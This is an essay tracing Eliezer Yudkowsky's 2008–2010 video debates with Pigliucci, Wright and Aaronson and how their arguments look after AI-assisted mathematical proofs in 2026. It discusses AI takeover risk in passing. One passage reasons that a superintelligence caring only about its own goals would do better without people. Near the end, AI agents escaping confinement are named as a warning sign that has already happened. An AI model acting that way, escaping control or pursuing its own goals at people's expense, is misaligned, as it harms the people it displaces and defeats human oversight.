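A few days before Zimmer and Carroll left, a commenter on Aaronson's blog had asked why the site's Singularity guests drew no similar protest. The cases differed, since creationism contradicts settled evidence, whereas how AI would develop was an open question, and Yudkowsky had faced real opponents in his AI debates. By Zimmer's standard, however, the commenter had a point. Another of Aaronson's readers had searched a large archive of research papers and found none by Yudkowsky, and there was little peer-reviewed work on an intelligence explosion for either side to rely on. A rule that excluded Behe on those grounds might have excluded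 the AI debates as well.

### Pigliucci and the simulated leaf

Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who had first trained as a biologist, met Yudkowsky in May 2010 for what the site called "The Great Singularity Debate". Yudkowsky began with three definitions of "Singularity", but according to a listener, Pigliucci soon moved the discussion from intelligence to consciousness. MIRI's index of transcripts labels the dialogue "on consciousness and uploading". Uploading means copying a person's mind to a computer.

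Pigliucci's main argument, which he returned to several times, was an analogy with photosynthesis, the process by which plants make sugar. A computer can simulate photosynthesis in as much detail as anyone likes, but the simulation won't produce any sugar. A computer that simulates a brain may likewise produce no mind. A mind may need particular materials, perhaps even carbon, as sugar does.

The premise is true, since a simulated leaf yields only a number for the amount of sugar a real leaf would have made. But the argument works only for processes whose product is a substance or a physical effect. Adding 17 and 25 gives 42 whether a person, a calculator or a simulated calculator does it. A simulated chess player can beat a real opponent, and if a simulated mathematician finds a proof, the proof is valid.

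Consciousness might be like sugar, because no one knows how brains produce consciousness, and it may depend on what brain cells physically do and not only on the pattern of signals among them. Solving problems is like addition, because a solution is information, and anyone can check whether it works. Yudkowsky argued similarly in the dialogue that a system that can answer questions on a broad enough range of subjects has what people mean by intelligence, and that saying it is "only simulating" intelligence adds nothing.

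His argument about danger requires only that a machine can solve problems, including the problem of designing better machines. Pigliucci, like Lanier, could therefore be right about consciousness without making an intelligence explosion any less likely. An unconscious machine could affect the world only through connected equipment or through people willing to carry out its plans, but a simulated leaf has no comparable way to turn its numbers into sugar.

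Luke Muehlhauser, who studied AI timelines for the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote that when weighing risks and benefits he mostly cared about what machines can do rather than how they do it. The philosopher David Chalmers also treated the questions separately in a lecture at Oxford that May. According to the Oxford Martin School's announcement, he would first analyse the argument for an intelligence explosion, then ask whether the resulting systems would be conscious and whether people could be among them.

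Pigliucci's scepticism matters most for that last question. If he was right, a person who uploaded and then destroyed their brain would be dead, even if the copy talked cheerfully, and a future of uploaded minds that looked wonderful from outside might have nobody in it to enjoy it. Anyone who wants an AI to be good for humanity has to care about this, even if it doesn't affect whether the AI is powerful.

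Pigliucci's position can also be defended as a claim about intelligence itself. The only general intelligence known in 2010, the human one, was also conscious. Perhaps thinking depends partly on consciousness, in which case a machine without it would fail at some tasks that humans can do. But if a computer can use physics to work out what each brain cell will do next, the simulated brain will give the same answers as the original, whether or not it feels anything.

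The best remaining objection is then speed. A Less Wrong commenter imagined that organic molecules might perform computations that silicon can reproduce only very slowly, just as an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer but may take far longer. If a simulated brain ran a million times slower than a real one, it would need about 2,700 years to do a day's thinking, and nobody would need to fear it. The commenter called this argument "feeble" but not ridiculous, and saw no sign that the brain works that way. Even if it did, a program may solve a problem without imitating a brain.

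One viewer reported that Pigliucci also imagined an AI looking at its goals from outside and spontaneously deciding to change them. Yudkowsky's usual answer was that a machine would judge any such change by the goals it already had. People sometimes revise their deepest aims, but usually because those aims conflict with another of their values, so this is the same disagreement Yudkowsky had with Aaronson.

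Viewers on Less Wrong called Pigliucci "utterly confused" and the dialogue painful to watch. A fairer viewer thought the photosynthesis analogy was coherent when applied to consciousness, and blamed Yudkowsky for not making Pigliucci say whether he was talking about consciousness. A listener had first mentioned the dialogue on the site in a thread asking whether Yudkowsky, who had been silent there for a month, was alive and well. That listener was glad to see the older sceptical and humanist movement talking to Less Wrong at all.

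### Wright and the direction of evolution

In a comment on *bhtv jaron lanier and yudkowsky*, one of the viewers who had asked for a debate with Robert Wright thought he and Yudkowsky could discuss Wright's book *Nonzero*. The two spoke in 2010, and Wright (2023) later reissued the recording as *AI, Evolution, and the Singularity*. Viewers argued mostly about evolution afterwards.

*Nonzero* takes its name from game theory, in which a non-zero-sum exchange is one where both sides can gain. Wright argued that such exchanges have driven history since life began, because those who cooperate tend to prosper, and that they have produced ever larger and more complex societies. Distant peoples were trading with each other by the second millennium BC, so on this account globalisation is only the latest stage of an old trend.

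Yudkowsky agreed that evolution is an optimisation process that reliably produces things that are good at something, but he denied that the process as a whole has an aim. In *An Alien God*, an earlier blog post, he had written that there are as many "evolutions" as there are breeding populations. Genes for better hunting spread among foxes, while genes for better escaping spread among rabbits. A fox's teeth and a rabbit's legs both look designed, but for opposite purposes, and nobody with a single plan would make both. According to viewers, he made the same argument to Wright, saying that evolution works against itself too much to count as pursuing a goal. Wright asked how he knew that. Towards the end, Wright suggested that some higher optimisation process might have created natural selection for a purpose.

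Wright's and Yudkowsky's positions are closer than they sound. Wright could accept everything about foxes and rabbits and still say that the process had been set up for a purpose, as an engineer might let thousands of random designs compete to find a good one. A Less Wrong commenter gave the example of a universe that somebody runs as a computer program to solve a problem. Another replied that evolution would then serve a purpose without acting purposefully. Unlike a thermostat, which contains some representation of its target temperature, evolution contains no representation of any goal. On this reading, Yudkowsky was right about how evolution works, but Wright was asking about its origin, a question that conflict between species can't settle.

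But the possibility of a purpose is not evidence that there is one. One viewer who sided with Wright attributed the appearance of direction to a selection effect, since people can find themselves only in a world whose history produced people, however unlikely that history was. Life existed on Earth for some four billion years before human intelligence appeared, and an asteroid may have had to strike at about the right time. The selection effect explains why the past seems to lead up to us and requires no purpose, so it supports Yudkowsky more than Wright. Wright has kept his view, and Horgan reports in Scientific American's *Does Evolution Have a "Higher Purpose"?* that Wright later answered the question with a "yes" in an essay for The New York Times.

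For AI, the trend towards cooperation matters more than the purpose behind it. If intelligence and cooperation have grown together for so long, a superintelligence might be expected to cooperate too. But cooperation benefits both sides only when each has something the other can't get more easily elsewhere. Suppose people's work were worth 10 units a year to a machine, but the land and energy that keep them alive would be worth 50. A machine that cared only about its own goals would do better without them. Wright's history is about creatures of roughly similar ability who needed each other, so it offers little evidence of how a far more capable mind would treat people it didn't need.

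Viewers heard little of that history. One Less Wrong commenter, a former competitive debater, complained that Wright had generously asked about Yudkowsky's field but Yudkowsky never asked about Wright's, so the evidence in Wright's books hardly came up. In the commenter's view, Yudkowsky won by getting Wright to argue in vocabulary that Wright didn't know. The same commenter suggested measuring the distance between two people by how many bits of information one would have to give the other before they agreed. A judge who starts closer to one debater tends to find that debater clearer and to mistake the other's unfamiliar points for errors. Less Wrong's readers had been reading Yudkowsky for years, so their praise is weak evidence that he won any of these debates, and their criticism of him deserves more weight.

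## Whom the dialogues reached, and how they were judged later

Less Wrong readers also make up most of the audience that left any record. Yudkowsky usually announced new videos on Overcoming Bias or Less Wrong, and people who already knew his essays watched them and argued about them in the comments. One commenter wrote that particular blog posts had come to mind as answers to almost every claim during the Horgan and Lanier dialogues, so the videos gave this viewer practice with arguments already learned from the posts.

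A few people came to Overcoming Bias from Bloggingheads. One first-time visitor commented on the Lanier dialogue that they had expected to sympathise with Lanier but were annoyed by his circular reasoning. Someone, perhaps the same person, told Yudkowsky to count them as a regular reader from then on. Another reader joined the discussion without watching the video. He had a dial-up connection, and would probably have skipped the video anyway because he thought sound and pictures distracted people from an argument. He remembered research from the 1990s in which juries judged most accurately from a transcript and least accurately from video, but he couldn't find the reference.

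### Readers propose opponents

*With whom shall I diavlog?*, a thread in which Yudkowsky asked whom he should talk to next, drew 163 comments. He warned readers that Bloggingheads couldn't call up the President of France, but said it had some standing with "mid-rank celebrities and academics". One reader wanted him to debate Dennett on whether the chance of smarter-than-human AI this century was above 5%, and expected one of them to change his mind. Another suggested the rock musician Andrew W.K., whose fans might be waiting for a new movement to join, and a third could not tell whether this suggestion was a joke.

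At least three of the people whom readers proposed in June 2009 later recorded a conversation with Yudkowsky: Aaronson in August, Gelman in October and Wright in 2010. The thread may not have been the reason, since viewers of the Lanier dialogue had already asked for Wright. When Aaronson's name came up, one reader replied that Aaronson was asleep at that moment in the reader's own house.

A reader called derekz told Yudkowsky that he did not come across well in the videos. Derekz said that Yudkowsky tended to ignore the substance of what the other person said, which made him look evasive or inattentive, and that he often crossed the line between confidence and "arrogant pomposity". He advised Yudkowsky to ask neutral people for specific criticism. Another reader blamed the opponents, arguing that the only direct reply to an incoherent statement is to ask what it means, and that if the explanation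 is no better, the time has been wasted. The reader added that doing this repeatedly would let the other person talk for the whole hour.

That defence is reasonable for the Lanier dialogue but not for the one with Aaronson two months later, because Aaronson was easy to follow and viewers still called Yudkowsky condescending. Not everyone minded his manner. One reader in the thread found the videos "extremely entertaining and educational" and wanted as many as possible.

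### Transcripts and the evidence of influence

Two of the five AI dialogues, those with Aaronson and Pigliucci, have transcripts. MIRI referred to the Aaronson conversation in "When Will AI Be Created?", an essay on timelines, and then published a transcript by three volunteers, Ethan Dickinson, Daniel Kokotajlo and Rick Schwall. MIRI's index has no transcripts for Horgan, Lanier or Wright, so anyone checking what they said has to watch the recordings.

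A Daniel Kokotajlo later co-wrote "AI 2027", a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research. He is probably the volunteer who transcribed the dialogue, since the name is rare, but MIRI gave only the volunteer's name. Even if he is, someone who spends hours typing out a conversation about superintelligence is already interested in the subject, so his work would show that he valued the dialogue but not that it sparked his interest.

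Nobody has produced view counts for the AI dialogues, or survey figures for how many Less Wrong readers first encountered Yudkowsky on video. The site's figure of 150,000 monthly visitors in 2006 is a poor guide to the dialogues' audience, because it predates these recordings and those visitors came mostly for politics.

The few personal accounts favour writing over video. A reader in the 2009 thread reported learning far more as a teenager from Yudkowsky's posts to an online forum, and from the statistician Cosma Shalizi's web notebooks, than from school. Horgan, who had spent an hour on camera with Yudkowsky, credited one of Yudkowsky's essays with helping him understand Bayes's theorem, or at least feel that he did. Yudkowsky referred Horgan's readers to his own paper "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" for the detailed case that an intelligence explosion could happen, calling it "unfortunately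 probably still the best source".

There is no direct evidence that the dialogues influenced effective altruism. The movement got its name after the last of them, so they could have affected it mainly through viewers who stayed on Less Wrong and later became effective altruists. This may well have happened, but no known account by an effective altruist describes it. The available evidence shows only that the dialogues brought Overcoming Bias a handful of new readers and that Lanier's performance made at least one viewer more sympathetic to AI research.

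### Pigliucci, Horgan and Wright

Pigliucci (2013), in *LessWrong on morality and logic*, called the Singularity and related ideas "borderline pseudoscience". He also accused people who expect to upload their minds of "crypto-dualism", meaning that they treat the mind as separate from the body without admitting it. In his view, consciousness is a biological phenomenon. He had taken the same position in the 2010 dialogue.

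Pigliucci was friendlier about Yudkowsky's view of morality. Yudkowsky had imagined three people who find a pie at the same moment in a place that nobody owns. One of them wants all of it, but he argued that a fair division is still a third each. He also argued that no rearrangement of the physical world could make it right to kill babies, and concluded that morality is a matter of logic "all the way down". Pigliucci largely agreed, but thought that logic needs starting assumptions. In his view, nothing in logic makes a conscious being better than a paperclip, and people make that assumption because of the kind of animal they are.

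Some of Pigliucci's readers thought that he and Yudkowsky disagreed less than he supposed. Pigliucci's objection also supports Yudkowsky's case about AI, because if people care about life because of their biology, a machine with a different origin could reason perfectly without caring about life at all.

Introducing his written interview with Yudkowsky in 2016, Horgan now called him "a stubbornly original theorist" and found his arrogance part of his charm. But he also gave him as an example of a smart person who believes preposterous things, along with the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead. Horgan admitted his mistake about Kurzweil but did not withdraw the comparison with religion. Yudkowsky had stopped using the word "Singularity" because it had collected too many incompatible meanings, a problem that had caused much of the trouble in their 2008 dialogue.

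Wright reissued the 2010 recording of his dialogue for paying subscribers as *Golden Oldie* (2023) on 28 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The label is affectionate but doesn't indicate who he thought was right.

Wright's later work suggests that the subject has become much more important to him. In September 2025 he spoke with the AI researcher David Krueger in *Two Visions of AI Apocalypse*, which he opened by bringing up Yudkowsky's new book on how AI might take over. Krueger offered an alternative in which people lose power gradually. Three weeks later Wright recorded *Rationalism and AI Doomerism* with Liron Shapira, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. It includes about three minutes on the old meeting with Yudkowsky. A reader called Liron had suggested opponents in the 2009 thread. This was probably Shapira, which would mean that one of the early viewers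 became an activist, though he was already reading Less Wrong at the time.

Wright and Shapira also spent about twelve minutes on Yudkowsky's comparison between AI and evolution. Wright has since made his own comparison in his book *The God Test*. According to Shermer's *Are We Building a God?* (2026), Wright argues that deep learning resembles evolution because neural networks discover solutions for themselves and sometimes recreate abilities that natural selection built into brains. Wright also thinks AI may be moving much faster than most people realise. The New Republic's *Adopt AI or Die?* describes the book as presenting both a singular opportunity and an epochal threat.

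In 2010 Wright and Yudkowsky argued about whether evolution has a purpose. Comparing evolution with deep learning raises a more practical problem, which is that if training produces solutions engineers didn't design, they may not know what else it has produced in the system.

### Aaronson on being wrong

Aaronson, then on leave at OpenAI, spoke with Yudkowsky again in 2023, in a podcast discussion with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, hosted by Coleman Hughes. In the transcript, which Aaronson posted as *Will AI Destroy Us?*, he was confident that AI would largely define the century and unsure of almost everything else. He said a single system trained on text from the internet could write code, compose poems and solve school mathematics problems, though nobody had designed it for any of these. He would not have expected this ten or twenty years earlier. Marcus agreed that machines would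 eventually be smarter than people, but thought it might take ten years or a thousand, an estimate as wide as Aaronson's in 2009.

Yudkowsky had changed his mind about what to do. In 2009 his institute hoped that a small team would build Friendly AI. In 2016 he told Horgan that the obvious plan would be "a Manhattan Project on an island somewhere", though he saw almost no hope of it happening. By 2023 he wanted an international treaty to stop anyone from training an AI more powerful than GPT-4, and wanted its members to be ready to destroy a data centre that broke the rules. He now said that people grow AIs more than they build them, and cannot shape what the AIs will want. Aaronson preferred to start with problems that researchers could solve, and worried that trying to prevent a catastrophe might cause one. He admitted that there might not be enough time for this approach.

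That December, some rationalists on Twitter mocked Aaronson for what he had said in the 2009 dialogue. He replied in *On being wrong about AI*, where he called the dialogue a "piss-poor performance" on his part and said he had known it at the time. He wrote that he had been wrong not to take seriously the possibility that AI would start to transform civilisation within about a decade.

Aaronson also argued in his own defense that Yudkowsky had seemed to expect somebody to discover a revolutionary "key" to AI. Instead, companies made neural networks larger and trained them on more data, and the networks kept improving. Neither man had foreseen this, and hardly any experts had either. Kurzweil had come closest, but his dates were so precise that Aaronson could not believe he had a sound method. Once Aaronson saw the evidence, during the pandemic, he changed his mind and went to work on AI safety.

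The machine-learning theorist Misha Belkin supported Aaronson in the comments. Belkin wrote that researchers in 2010 thought they understood learning fairly well, and that their theory implied no known method could achieve such progress. He thought new methods might have taken a hundred years or a thousand. Another commenter told Aaronson, "You were wrong for the right reasons. Eliezer was right for the wrong reasons." This is fair about how AI improved but less fair about the danger, because Yudkowsky's argument that a capable machine could have bad goals never depended on who discovered what.

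Aaronson's own explanation of his mistake is more useful than his defence. He had described his uncertainty in 2009 as being "in the exponent", meaning that he didn't know whether to expect tens, hundreds or thousands of years. Suppose he had thought each of these equally likely:

| Years from 2009 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | one third |
| 100 to 1,000 | one third |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | one third |

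The first row covers the range Yudkowsky gave, 2019 to 2109. Someone with exactly the uncertainty Aaronson described should therefore have given Yudkowsky's forecast about a one-in-three chance, far too high to ignore. These probabilities are only an illustration, but Aaronson drew the same lesson. He had demanded evidence from people who predicted dramatic change but not from those who predicted that things would stay the same. He thought most of the world had made this mistake about COVID in early 2020.

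His critics also disliked his 2% estimate of the chance that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone. He explained, jokingly, that this was the geometric mean (about 2.2%) of the 50% that his rationalist friends would consider sane and the 0.1% that his other friends would. He added that the estimate covered only the classic scenario of a machine pursuing one goal at everyone's expense, and that he thought a catastrophe in which AI played some part was much more likely.

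A commenter also returned to the question of whether greater intelligence brings better goals, quoting an earlier post in which Aaronson had argued that education has, on the whole, improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them. The commenter replied with a strong counterexample, that German universities were among the best in the world until the Nazis took over.

### The timelines in 2026

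By September 2026 Aaronson had gone further, writing in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that the Singularity had already started but was "wildly unevenly distributed". He still unloaded his own dishwasher, but didn't expect anybody to need him to prove a theorem ever again. He said that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge civilisation would face in their lifetimes, and that he himself had been wrong.

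He also answered Horgan's 2008 charge. He agreed that AI doom sounds like an apocalyptic religion and that Yudkowsky seems like a prophet, but he wrote that people no longer had to believe in extrapolations, only in the front-page news. He compared this to being asked to accept Jesus after Jesus has returned.

Huxiu's *奇迹与恐惧的年代* (2026), a Chinese commentary that borrows the title of Aaronson's post, appeared three days later and opened with the 2009 dialogue. Its account closely follows the one Aaronson gave in 2023. New readers on another continent were thus learning of the dialogue through Aaronson's apology for it, seventeen years after it was recorded.

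Aaronson soon had a more personal reason to think about 2009, the year he and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about how much faster quantum computers can be. The chance that a quantum algorithm answers "yes" is a polynomial in the bits of its input, with a degree at most twice the number of times the algorithm reads the input. They conjectured that if such a polynomial varies appreciably, at least one bit has a sizeable influence on it. An ordinary computer can then read that bit, look for the next influential one, and continue until the remaining polynomial is nearly constant. This gives the answer for most inputs without vastly more reads than the quantum computer needs. According to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026), an exponential advantage of this kind therefore requires structure in the input.

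In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, obtained with an internal Claude model. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, reported that some researchers had built their whole programmes around the problem. He was pleased to have been right but disappointed that people had not proved it first, as he thought they very probably would have, given some more years.

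Two weeks later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalled that someone at dinner the night before had asked whether this was still several years away, and that he had advised them not to be sure. In a 2023 comment on Aaronson's apology, the physicist Mark Srednicki had written that even human-level AI was nowhere close and that ChatGPT couldn't yet multiply.

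These proofs are strong evidence that machines able to do the work of the best mathematicians are not thousands of years away. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence, which would have to excel at much more than mathematics, a field where answers are unusually easy to check. They also don't show that a machine improved itself. Two people led the effort on Aaronson's conjecture, using a model that another company had built.

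Even if superintelligence arrives soon, how much that counts against Aaronson depends on what he meant in 2009. If he was as uncertain as the table suggests, arrival within Yudkowsky's range would favour Yudkowsky's forecast by only three to one, because Aaronson would have given that range a one-third probability. If he meant that superintelligence would almost certainly take thousands of years, as at least one listener understood him, he would have been badly wrong. In either case, Yudkowsky would deserve only modest credit for accuracy, because his range spanned ninety years.

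Aaronson's doubts about how AI would develop have held up better. He recalled in September that twenty years ago, he and his colleagues found it implausible that a superintelligence would emerge from a hacker's basement without warning. They expected to see signs first, such as AI agents escaping from confinement and AIs solving famous mathematical problems, and both have now happened. But warnings help only if people act on them, and Aaronson thought many people were still inventing reasons to dismiss each new achievement.

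On 25 November, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that the past week was very much how he had always imagined the beginning of an AI singularity. He hoped it would be confined to "our little corner of the world that involves hard math problems". He can't learn from a proof whether it will be, or whether an AI will keep the values its makers tried to give it. He and Yudkowsky had failed to agree on the question of values in 2009.
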